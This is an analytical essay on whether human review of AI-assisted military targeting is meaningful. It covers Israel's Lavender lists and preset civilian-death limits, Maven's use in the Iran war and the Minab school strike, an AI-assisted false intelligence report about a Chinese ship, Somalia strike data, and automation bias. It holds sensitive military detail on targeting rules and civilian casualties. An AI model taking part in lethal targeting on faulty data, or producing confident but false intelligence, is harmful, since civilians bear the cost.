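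The number of Maven users has also grown, from more than 20,000 in May 2025, according to CSIS, to more than 100,000 in September 2026, according to Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Both users and targets have increased about fivefold, though over different periods. If the number of reviewers had grown as fast as the number of users, the time per target would not have changed. It seems unlikely that reviewers increased that fast, because Maven's users also do many other jobs, such as summarising intelligence reports and tracking friendly forces. But we can't tell from the number of targets alone how hurried the reviewers were.

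### Approving a rule in Gaza

An armed force that can't judge every person on a long list can instead use list approval, in which one authorisation covers many people, or everyone who meets a rule, without a separate judgement on each. A senior officer can judge the rule once, and the force can then apply it to everyone who fits.

Commanders have always issued general rules about whom their forces may attack, and these rules normally guide the officer who examines a particular target. The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine said that in Gaza, the rules on attacking junior fighters largely replaced that examination.

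The officers said that after the sample check led the army to give blanket permission for Lavender's lists, they were to treat the marking of a man almost as an order. They did not have to find out why the software had marked him or look at the raw intelligence. They only had to confirm that the target was male, which they could usually do by listening to a recording of the target's voice. Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake.

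"B.", the senior officer who trusted the system, said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". If the target was a man, B. could approve the bombing, subject to a check on the expected civilian deaths.

Lack of time alone doesn't explain why B. spent 20 seconds on each man rather than five minutes. He had other work to do, and the army was demanding more targets, but even 90 checks of 20 seconds take only half an hour. He said officers had checked more thoroughly at first and stopped once they found that the system was right most of the time. The formula gives the most time reviewers could spend on a target, but their instructions can set a much shorter time.

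The male-or-female check could catch an error only when the person targeted was female. If a fighter had given his phone to his wife, the officer would hear a woman's voice and stop the strike, but if he had given it to his brother, the officer would hear a man and approve it. The check would not have removed any of the 5,700 men the software wrongly marked in the invented example of the strict threshold.

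The officers described fixed answers to most of the other questions that a reviewer would normally ask about a target:

| Question | Reported answer for a junior man marked by Lavender |
|---|---|
| Is he a fighter? | Yes, if he is on the list and male |
| When can the air force attack him? | When the tracking software detects him at home |
| How many civilians may die with him? | Up to a preset number, 15 or 20 for much of the early war |
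| Which weapon? | An unguided bomb, if his building has only a few floors |

The army used unguided bombs on junior men because guided ones were expensive and scarce. It generally spared those who lived in high-rises, since killing them there would have required a more expensive weapon.

The list also reached the tracking software with little scrutiny. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the software in a day, entirely on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had fallen. At two hours each, judging that many people would take one person 240 ten-hour days. "In retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made," the officer said. He said such decisions did not go to high levels.

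### Preset numbers of civilian deaths

Two of +972's sources said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter in the first weeks of the war. In earlier operations, it had allowed none for targets of that rank. The sources said the same number applied whatever the fighter's age or role, and that nobody weighed his importance against the lives of the particular family.

The army allowed more civilian deaths when the target held a higher rank. On several occasions, it authorised more than 100 civilian deaths to kill a battalion or brigade commander. One source said it authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, who commanded Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade.

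The limit for junior men also changed. B. said that in the first week officers hardly counted the people in a house. The limit then fell to five, and he found it very difficult to attack, "because if the whole family was home, we couldn't bomb it". Later the army raised the limit again. Whoever changed the limit probably affected more lives than any officer who reviewed individual targets.

The United States has also used preset limits on the number of civilians a strike may kill. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the American-led war against Islamic State, said that the limit was typically zero for an attack on a low-level commander and would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden. He had to ask the head of CENTCOM for special permission to carry out an attack that might kill 15 civilians. A strike above the American limit went to a more senior person for a decision. "A.", an officer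 in an Israeli target operation room, said that his unit could kill up to 20 civilians "even without special permission". A preset limit adds human judgement if someone has to reconsider any strike that would exceed it, but it removes judgement from every strike below it if everyone treats any lower number of deaths as acceptable.

### Who decided, and whether a rule can be better

In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch stresses that how the army used its systems came down to "human decisions". He is right. People, rather than software, decided that 15 civilian deaths were acceptable and that confirming a man's sex was enough. But they made these decisions about categories of people, and it is possible that nobody involved in a strike ever considered whether there was good reason to kill the man whose house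 they bombed.

There is a case for deciding this way. A senior officer with legal advice and time to think may write a better rule than a tired junior officer would apply to his hundredth target of the day. Rules also lead to the same decision for similar people, while angry or grieving officers may not decide so consistently. B. trusted the software partly for this reason.

A bad rule causes the same mistake in every case it covers, so an armed force that relies on rules has to keep checking them. The army checked one sample of Lavender's output but kept changing the threshold and the definition of a Hamas operative. "Mistakes were treated statistically," one source said. A sensible statistical policy would have included checking a new sample after each change, but none of the officers described such a check.

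### The dispute over the 20-second checks

The Israeli military rejects this account, pointing to its rule that an analyst must examine each target independently. It told +972 that its AI systems are only "auxiliary tools" for officers. Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, also describe a longer process, in which lawyers and more senior intelligence officers examine the software's recommendations in a "target room". Mimran says they sometimes send targets back.

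Elliott argues that both sides could be telling the truth, because the IDF and the academics describe how the process should work, while the officers describe what happened under pressure. He also points out that the IDF has not explicitly denied the 20-second reviews. His explanation is plausible, but it is not further evidence for the officers' version, because his knowledge of how officers used Lavender comes mostly from the same interviews.

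In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) study how American cadets respond to advice from algorithms. In a footnote, they say that the early reports of officers having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation in which some sources described much longer checks. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

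The 20-second figure needs care because it comes from B. alone, although several of the officers said that the only required check was whether the target was male. +972's follow-up article attributes the figure to "intelligence officers" in general, which goes further than the original investigation. The evidence does not establish that every Israeli strike got 20 seconds of review.

Both accounts may be accurate, because B. was describing junior men whom Lavender marked early in the war. Officers could have spent hours on senior commanders, or on junior men later in the war. Spending those hours on commanders would fit the view of the officer who thought junior militants weren't worth an analyst's time.

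Kahn and colleagues' alternative explanation also describes a form of list approval, because a commander who accepts a certain level of confidence for a whole list has approved a rule, whatever the analysts do next. The important question is whether an analyst then had the time and information to overrule the software in a particular case. Records of when officers opened and approved each recommendation, and which intelligence they looked at, would do much to answer it.

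### Could automation leave more time for judgement?

Supporters of these systems argue that automating the dull part of the work gives people more time for the difficult part. Drew Cukor, the retired colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and about 3% analysing it. The volume of images may help explain why. According to CSIS, a satellite company estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said staff used to move information by hand between eight or nine systems.

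Cukor's figure makes this argument stronger than it first appears. Suppose ten reviewers handle 50 targets a day, with two hours for each, and spend 97% of their time gathering data. That leaves about three and a half minutes to analyse each target. If software gathers all the data, the same people could handle 1,000 targets a day, twenty times as many, and spend six minutes analysing each one. They would have less time for analysis than before only if there were more than about 1,670 targets a day. At 5,000, they would have 72 seconds to analyse each one.

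The 97% is a rough recollection by the man who started the project, and the calculation is sensitive to it. If analysts had really spent 20% of their time on analysis, the break-even point would be 250 targets a day. Analysts also sometimes judge data while gathering it. An analyst who fetches three reports by hand may notice that one is two years old, but may miss this when a single screen combines all three.

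A bigger problem is that commanders can use the time they save to pursue more targets. C., another of +972's sources, said that if officers had to abandon an attack they moved on, because "You have another 36,000 waiting." According to O'Connor, Admiral Cooper told Washington in July that his forces had mostly exhausted the list of designated targets in Iran. A commander in that position can slow down or ask for more targets. Probasco reports that the general who championed Maven at the 18th Airborne Corps measured its progress by the efficiency of targeting. This gave the developers a reason to pursue speed. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that would prevent such harm, so they don't get them.

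Stanley says he wants fewer errors as well as more speed. In Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*, he argues that people and machines both make mistakes alone, and that a good combination would make far fewer. That could well be true, but 13,000 strikes in 38 days are not evidence for it. In Lewis's experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He warns that an AI system that copies the existing process would repeat those errors faster, and an armed force that doesn't assess the effects afterwards can't know whether its tools are helping.

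Armed forces could test the argument with data that they already have or could easily collect. They could first compare how many minutes people spent weighing the evidence on each target before and after a system was introduced, using similar kinds of target. If the supporters are right, that number should rise, or at least hold steady as the number of targets grows. Records of refusals would also help, particularly if they showed whether reviewers refused fewer targets on busy days. During exercises, armed forces could also add known false targets to the queue and count how many the reviewers caught.

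The most important data would be how often strikes hit the wrong target and how many civilians they harmed. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, looked at early American use of AI in Somalia. It found no evidence that AI reduced civilian harm, which increased after the US began using it. This before-and-after comparison can't establish AI's effect on civilian harm, because the rules, the enemy and the number of strikes may have changed at the same time. But anyone who says that AI made the strikes safer needs to explain the increase.

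Frequent model updates will make such studies harder. Kane and Chaudhry report that a Pentagon strategy from January 2026 requires the department to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release. Reviewers may switch to a new model before researchers have data on enough strikes to measure how well they worked with the old one.

### Weapons that choose people after launch

An autonomous weapon that selects people after launch would reduce the time spent on each person to zero. A commander would approve a description of the target, an area and a period of time, and the weapon would attack whoever in that area matched the description. This goes beyond approving a list, because the commander would have no names to review. An officer who has doubts about someone on Lavender's list can still remove him before the strike.

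+972's follow-up article said in April 2024 that Israel was not relying on fully autonomous weapons in Gaza. Such weapons are more likely to be found in the war in Ukraine, because jamming there often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that needs no pilot can keep operating without that link.

In the better-documented uses of AI in Ukraine, however, the software doesn't choose people as targets. Kahn and colleagues describe Ukrainian systems such as Delta and Kropyva, which combine battlefield sensor data and make recommendations to soldiers. Tech Brew mentions AI that helps drones to navigate. In one common arrangement, a pilot picks a target on a screen and software steers the drone over the last stretch, though the pilot can't call off the attack once the link is gone. In March 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone,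 2026) reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the Minab strike exposed a familiar danger of "semi-autonomous" warfare. The developer was warning about systems that leave part of the work to people, not documenting a weapon that chose its own victim.

In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency made the stronger claim that a Russian attack drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. This is one side's account of what an enemy weapon can do, and it doesn't establish that a V2U has ever picked out and killed a particular person without a pilot's approval. That would be difficult to prove, because a video of the attack might look the same whether a pilot or a program chose the target.

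## When the human check relies on the same data as the machine

Giving a reviewer more time prevents a mistaken strike only if the reviewer can discover the mistake. Suppose a program recommends a building because a database lists it as a barracks. The officer reviewing the recommendation reads the same database entry and agrees. If the soldiers moved out five years ago and nobody updated the entry, the officer will reach the same wrong answer whether the review takes 20 seconds or a whole morning.

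Nothing on the screen gave this officer any reason for doubt, so the mistake was neither carelessness nor automation bias. The Washington Institute argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. To do that, they need information that the machine didn't use, or at least the ability to interpret the same information better.

### Why a second look can add so little

The value of a second check depends on how often it fails in the cases where the first check has already failed:

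P(both wrong) = P(software wrong) × P(reviewer wrong, given that the software is wrong)

If the software and the human reviewer are each wrong one time in ten and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong one time in 100. If they rely on the same faulty record, the reviewer may miss nearly all of the software's errors, and the two together then fail almost as often as the software alone. A reviewer's general error rate is therefore a poor guide to how much protection the review provides.

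In an invented example, software recommends 1,000 sites as military targets, 50 of which have since passed into civilian use. For only five of the 50, the old records contain a clue to the change, such as a remark that contradicts the site's classification. New satellite images would contain a clue for 45. Each reviewer works alone and notices 80% of the available clues.

| Reviewers per site | Civilian sites left, old record | Civilian sites left, new image |
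|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| One | 46 | 14 |
| Two | 45 | 7 |
| Three | 45 | 5 |

One reviewer with a new image does far better than three with the old record, even though three reviewers would add more signatures to the file. Even with new images, the reviewer would miss five of the buildings, because they look the same from above as they did before. To find those, someone would need a different kind of evidence, such as a local directory or an informant.

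A person who checks the same photograph as the software may still catch its errors. According to Pentagon data reported in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly roughly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. With a gap that large, a reviewer could correct many of the software's mistakes, but only by looking at the image and not just at a label such as "truck". The figures are old, and newer models may do much better.

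A summary leaves out clues that are in the raw data. An officer who sees that a man has a Lavender score of 80 can't tell whether the score comes from his name appearing in a Hamas file or from his frequent changes of address.

Shared errors are also hard to spot when copies look like separate sources. Staff may find the same building marked as a barracks in a database, on a map and in an intelligence report. If all three come from one analyst's assessment, they are one piece of evidence. A second source is a useful check only if it could differ from the first when the first is wrong.

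### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, the United States struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. AP (2026) called it the deadliest reported strike of the war. The Americans believed they were attacking a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Because the target was a site rather than a person, the case is evidence about how armed forces check their targets, but not about how well software identifies individuals.

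The school building had once been part of the base. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015 and that it had its own entrances by early 2016. The school may still have had links to the Guard Corps' navy, but it was plainly no longer a naval facility.

In 2019, at least one American analyst used a digital intelligence tool to flag changes at the site, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the LA Times. The tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops its targets, so the information never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the database.

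Those repeated reviews are the clearest example of a shared error in this case. Each new reviewer apparently started from an entry that called the building a naval facility, and the correction existed only where the reviewers had no reason to look. More time alone might not have saved the school, since some of the reviews presumably took place before the war, when there was less hurry.

The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, around three years after the wall and the new entrances appeared. If both dates are right, the image should have shown them, so its age can't be the whole explanation. A wall around a building on the edge of a base isn't suspicious by itself, but it becomes a clue when someone compares the image with an earlier one that has no wall.

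Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* similarly argues that reviewers who relied on old data had no obvious cause to question the target unless they compared recent satellite photographs with earlier ones. Military experts told Semafor it was unclear whether anyone had asked for such a comparison. A fair amount of public information also showed a school at the location, so a reviewer could have found the mistake without secret intelligence, but would first have needed a reason to search.

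### The people and warnings that might have caught it

The Pentagon used to employ more people to look for such reasons. Its civilian harm teams worked with commanders on target planning, helped compile no-strike lists that included schools, and reported where civilians were concentrated. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams by 90%, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026). The teams were valuable partly because they asked a different question. An analyst trying to confirm that a site is a naval base will search for signs of a navy, while someone asking where local children spend the day will consult other sources.

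A full team might not have found this school either, because earlier reviews had missed it. A no-strike list protects a school only after someone has recorded the building as one. But the cuts removed people who might have supplied a second source, just as the number of targets was about to rise sharply.

Before the strike on a school in Minab, the Pentagon's target-development platform reportedly warned staff repeatedly to re-verify outdated intelligence. Three sources told CNN that staff ignored these warnings for the sake of "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

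The alert about old data showed that the entry might no longer be reliable, though it could not show that the building was a school. If CNN's sources are right, the building looked like a valid target because its record was out of date, and nobody checked the record, despite knowing this, because they were short of time. Re-verifying every old entry among that day's 1,000 or more targets would have meant a shorter list or a later start.

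### How much of the blame belongs to AI

The first official explanations played down the role of AI. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the error was unlikely to have come from new technology and was probably a human mistake common in wartime. Semafor's sources also blamed people rather than AI.

In September 2026, Bloomberg published an investigation that gave AI a larger role, citing officials involved in an unreleased internal Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that the review found flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and an overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike. Erfan's newsletter is openly partisan, and its headline goes further than the reported findings, in which AI was one of several causes.

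These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. The false classification was years old, so AI didn't invent the target. But people can rely too much on software that has correctly processed false information, especially if a modern interface makes an old entry look current. In that case, the failure would be that staff treated the system's output as though someone had recently checked the site.

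Press accounts also disagree about what the software did. The Decoder reports that Claude, Anthropic's large language model, worked inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times says Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Neither account establishes that Claude proposed the school. If a model did rank or recommend it using the target database, the model would have relied on the same faulty data as the human reviewers.

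Adding AI to verify targets could help or achieve almost nothing, depending on the data it uses. A program that compared each target's latest image with older ones, or searched public maps for schools at the same coordinates, might have found the problem in Minab. It could check thousands of sites this way, which human analysts could not. A second model using the same database would probably have produced the same result as the first.

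### The death toll and the question of responsibility

Reports of the death toll differ. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. The Arms Control Association put the total at more than 170, mostly students, and Erfan puts it at more than 150. Bloomberg counted at least 123 children, which doesn't contradict the Iranian count. All these sources agree that most of the dead were children.

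President Donald Trump publicly blamed Iran. The New York Times reported that by 11 March, a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Investigators submitted their findings to CENTCOM in April, but an official told CNN that the military needed to examine the case further because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. In May, the head of CENTCOM said the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

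More than 120 days after the strike, AP found that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the findings. On 13 July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release them (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The review was still unreleased when Bloomberg described it in September.

This secrecy limits what anyone outside the Pentagon can conclude about the human check. The published accounts rely heavily on unnamed officials, some of whom may want to protect an office, commander or program. The review could establish who looked at the site before the strike, which images they saw and who dismissed the alerts. Those answers would show whether the main problem was missing information or a decision not to look for it.

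### A false report about a Chinese ship

During the same war, American officials caught another error before anyone acted on it. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report, circulated across the US military in the spring, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to intercept the ship.

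An analyst used a chatbot to assess intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo, and the resulting report was wrong, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). Officials discovered the error shortly before a planned US operation to board the ship. CNN's account comes from four anonymous sources.

It is unclear how much the chatbot contributed to the mistake. Some headlines called the intelligence AI-generated or fake, but *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the mistaken identification to the analyst and says AI helped to prepare the report. An analyst working alone could have made the same mistake, but a chatbot can make it harder to catch because it can produce a fluent, confident assessment from thin evidence, and a reader of the report may not know which judgements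 came from the analyst.

Circulating the report also made it look better supported than it was. Planners, commanders and crews could all have prepared for the operation based on one assessment of the cargo. Their preparations showed that they took the report seriously, not that it was true. The problem is the same as with the three reviewers who had one old record, except that in this case somebody found the mistake in time.

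The near miss is evidence that later checks can work, even after an operation is well under way. Intercepting a ship takes preparation, which probably helped. A missile strike on a fixed site can leave less time between the decision and the harm. A crew that boards a ship can also still discover that the cargo is harmless. But we can't infer from one success how often checks succeed, because errors that nobody discovers are never reported as near misses.

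### The van in Barisha

Software can also add information that people lack. On 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was directed at the compound. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven's image-recognition software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book on the project.

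The attack killed two men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat survived but lost his right arm. He told NPR that the three were farm workers and that his friends were driving him home from an olive press. Days after the raid, General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said that militants unconnected to Islamic State had headed to the scene and that the van "displayed hostile intent ...".

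In Minab, the reviewers believed the same false information that the database contained. In Barisha, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the people it alerted then had to decide who was inside. The van's direction was weak evidence, because an innocent driver might have taken the same road. Michigan Public (2023) reported that the shortest route to Barakat's village ran through Barisha, and Barakat said the men didn't know that Baghdadi or American troops were nearby.

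A 14-page Pentagon review later concluded that the attack had harmed no civilians and that the men had shown hostile intent by failing to heed warning shots. But Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*, by a researcher at Airwars, points out that the troops fired those shots only seconds before the strike. A frightened farm worker and an attacker might well have behaved the same way in those seconds.

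The reviewers did have independent evidence from NPR and Airwars, including Barakat's testimony, but they rejected his account. A second source can't correct a decision if reviewers treat ambiguous behaviour as proof of hostility. The Pentagon opened another review after further reporting by NPR, but never released the results.

A commander ordered this strike, so Shabibi's term "AI-powered attack" gives the software too large a role. The detection still mattered if the van would otherwise have passed unnoticed. Better sensors bring more people to a commander's attention, and the commander may misjudge any of them.

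### Somalia before and after Maven

A few cases can't show whether AI makes strikes safer or more dangerous overall. Shabibi's study, published by Airwars and the news site The Intercept, therefore compared American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts for the two years on either side of that date, from which the deaths per strike are calculated.

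| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Minimum civilian deaths more than tripled, an increase of 54. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. On that basis, the larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the additional deaths, and the higher rate of deaths per strike accounts for about 19.

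The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weak. The rates of one in seven and one in five represent about nine of 64 strikes and about 31 of 153. With numbers this small, chance could easily produce such a difference. Deaths per strike are even less stable, because a single strike can kill many people.

The rise in the number of strikes is too large to dismiss as chance, and it is consistent with Maven's goals, which included finding more targets and speeding up the targeting cycle. But according to The Intercept (2020), Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017, which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians. Strikes surged the following month, long before Maven arrived.

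The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. In The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*, a drone pilot and strike analyst who served in Somalia in 2018 said there was "almost no quality control on the vetting of the strikes". He said a strike in Afghanistan normally had to meet five conditions, such as the absence of civilians, but the military relaxed them in Africa. Dropping a condition can remove an independent check whether or not the military uses AI.

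The date of the rule change also complicates the comparison, because the looser rules applied for about nine months of the "before" period and all of the "after" period. A better test would compare the months just before and just after December 2017, when the formal rules were more alike. But that would leave only a few dozen strikes in the earlier months, too few to detect anything but a large effect.

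Researchers also don't know which strikes used Maven. The Pentagon rarely discloses this, and Shabibi concedes that establishing AI's role in enough cases is "nigh impossible". According to Airwars, the US military first publicly linked Maven to individual strikes in 2024, after attacks in Iraq. Those strikes reportedly killed up to three civilians, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty.

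According to Manson's book, the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because engineers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars. If so, the military was trying out new software in a place where its other safeguards were already weak.

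Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's "superior technology" was critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war. The Somali figures don't confirm this, since they show no reduction in civilian harm after Maven arrived. They also don't show that AI caused the increase, and Maven may have prevented some deaths that the looser rules would have caused. To find out, researchers would need the Pentagon's records of which strikes used Maven, so they could compare strikes with and without it under the same rules.

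## How people respond to a machine's recommendation

A reviewer with enough time and good independent evidence can still give a machine's recommendation too much weight (automation bias) or too little, rejecting advice that is right (algorithm aversion). Either error can get civilians killed, because the reviewer may approve a strike on a wrongly marked man or ignore a correct warning that a building is a school.

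*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a lorry that the software has labelled a missile launcher. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, for example by overlooking a family that the software did not detect. Some people keep trusting a system despite strong evidence that it is wrong. Faulty accounting software at the British Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran its branches, because those who relied on the software found it easier to believe that hundreds of people had stolen money than that the software was wrong.

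Algorithm aversion often begins when people see an algorithm make a mistake. According to *Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains*, people may then prefer human judgement even if the algorithm does better on average. They may forgive a colleague's mistakes sooner.

A reviewer can approve a wrong recommendation without being biased. Some reviewers of the Minab school may have had no way to know the recommendation was wrong, and the Israeli officers who relied on Lavender's lists were following a policy. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* attributes the real risks of military AI to how people use it and sometimes over-rely on it. That is partly right, but it can put too much blame on the reviewer. In their study of American cadets, Kahn and colleagues point out that senior decision-makers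 are at fault if an armed force's procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

People tend to make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Lyell and Coiera reported this in a 2016 review of earlier experiments, which Kahn and colleagues cite.

One likely reason is that checking an accurate system is unrewarding. Suppose a thorough check takes ten minutes and always reveals any error. A reviewer will find an error every 100 minutes on average if one recommendation in ten is wrong, but only about every 33 hours if one in 200 is wrong. Staying alert for that long is hard, and the reviewer can easily conclude that the checks are a waste of time. The Israeli officers who gave up thorough checks of Lavender's output may have reached that conclusion.

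People also lose practice at tasks a machine does for them. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe the crash of Air France Flight 447, whose crew stalled the aircraft after the autopilot shut off and then failed to recognise the stall. Automation had made stalls rare, so pilots had little practice in dealing with them. An analyst who has approved correct recommendations for months may similarly become worse at identifying targets unaided.

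A more accurate system can lead to fewer mistaken strikes even if its reviewers become complacent. In a hypothetical example, one system gets 100 of 1,000 recommendations wrong, and alert reviewers catch half of the errors, leaving 50 mistaken strikes. A better system gets only 20 wrong, and complacent reviewers catch two, leaving 18. But if commanders trust the better system so much that they triple the number of strikes, 54 would be mistaken, more than with the less accurate system.

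### Patriot crews and the USS Vincennes

Long before Maven, American forces used software that helped people identify targets in a few minutes or less. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, a ship-based air-defence system, work in similar ways, but the two services gave people different roles. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default mode, and crews trained largely through rote drills. The Navy's training and doctrine favoured human decisions.

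During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in a mode that required a person to confirm the engagement, and the person confirmed it against a misidentified target. Crews had learned to react quickly and to trust the system "without question".

Real threats were also very rare. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the first 30 days saw 41,000 aircraft sorties and only nine missile attacks that Patriot batteries might have been expected to counter. If, for illustration, the system had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine genuine ones. An operator who trusted an alarm because the system was almost always right about aircraft could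 therefore still be wrong.

The battery that shot down the Tornado also lacked its communications suite, which was still in transit, so the crew presumably had fewer ways to check. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who led the Army's effort to make Patriot operators more vigilant after these incidents, attributes them to a mix of human and machine failures.

The usual example of the opposite mistake is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser equipped with Aegis. On 3 July 1988, it was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both airliners and fighters used. An operator picked up a military identification signal, probably from a fighter on the ground, and attributed it to the airliner. The crew labelled the aircraft an F-14 fighter and, as it came closer, told the captain that it was descending towards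 the ship. He fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's own data showed that the airliner was climbing. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that the officer advising the captain on air threats passed on reports of a descent without checking the display in front of him. The investigation raised the possibility of "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced that an attack is under way reject information that doesn't fit.

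Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita go further and say that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, but the official record doesn't support this. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that identifying the type of aircraft was "still a matter for human judgment". Aegis had measured the altitude correctly and received the airliner's civilian signal, but Iranian military aircraft could send that signal too. The crew disregarded correct data, which is not quite the same as rejecting a correct recommendation.

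The system's design also made the data easy to misread. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time. Ding (2024) reports in *Machine Failing* that the displays had no indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare readings from different times in their heads or on paper. An engineer at the company that built Aegis had screamed at his boss while arguing for such an indicator in the 1970s.

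The software may even have caused the false report. Cox (2018), the director of the US Navy's history office, writes in *The Fog of War* that the captain asked about the aircraft by its track number, 4474. By then the computer had given the airliner another number and reassigned 4474 to an American naval jet, which was descending. Ding considers this possible but not certain, and says the system should have alerted operators to the change. Another explanation is that someone mistook the airliner's decreasing distance for decreasing altitude.

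The false report may not have been decisive. Crowe thought it probably was not, given how many other signs seemed hostile, but the general who then led CENTCOM thought it might have been. The captain had less than a minute to make the final decision.

The commander of the USS Sides, a smaller ship nearby, saw on his own radar that the aircraft was climbing, detected no emissions typical of an F-14 and concluded that it was an airliner. According to Cox, he didn't pass this on because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its more advanced radar, had a better picture. He couldn't see what the Vincennes's system showed, and the crew there disregarded its accurate data.

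### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

Stress, poor displays and bad luck occur together in real incidents, but experiments can separate some of these influences. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as tail shape to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They first completed five untimed practice rounds with feedback on whether they were right.

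Participants then had ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and only seven or ten seconds to answer. After most answers, they received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing, and decided at random whether the advice would be right.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. With an AI adviser, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do, while people with more knowledge also understand its limits.

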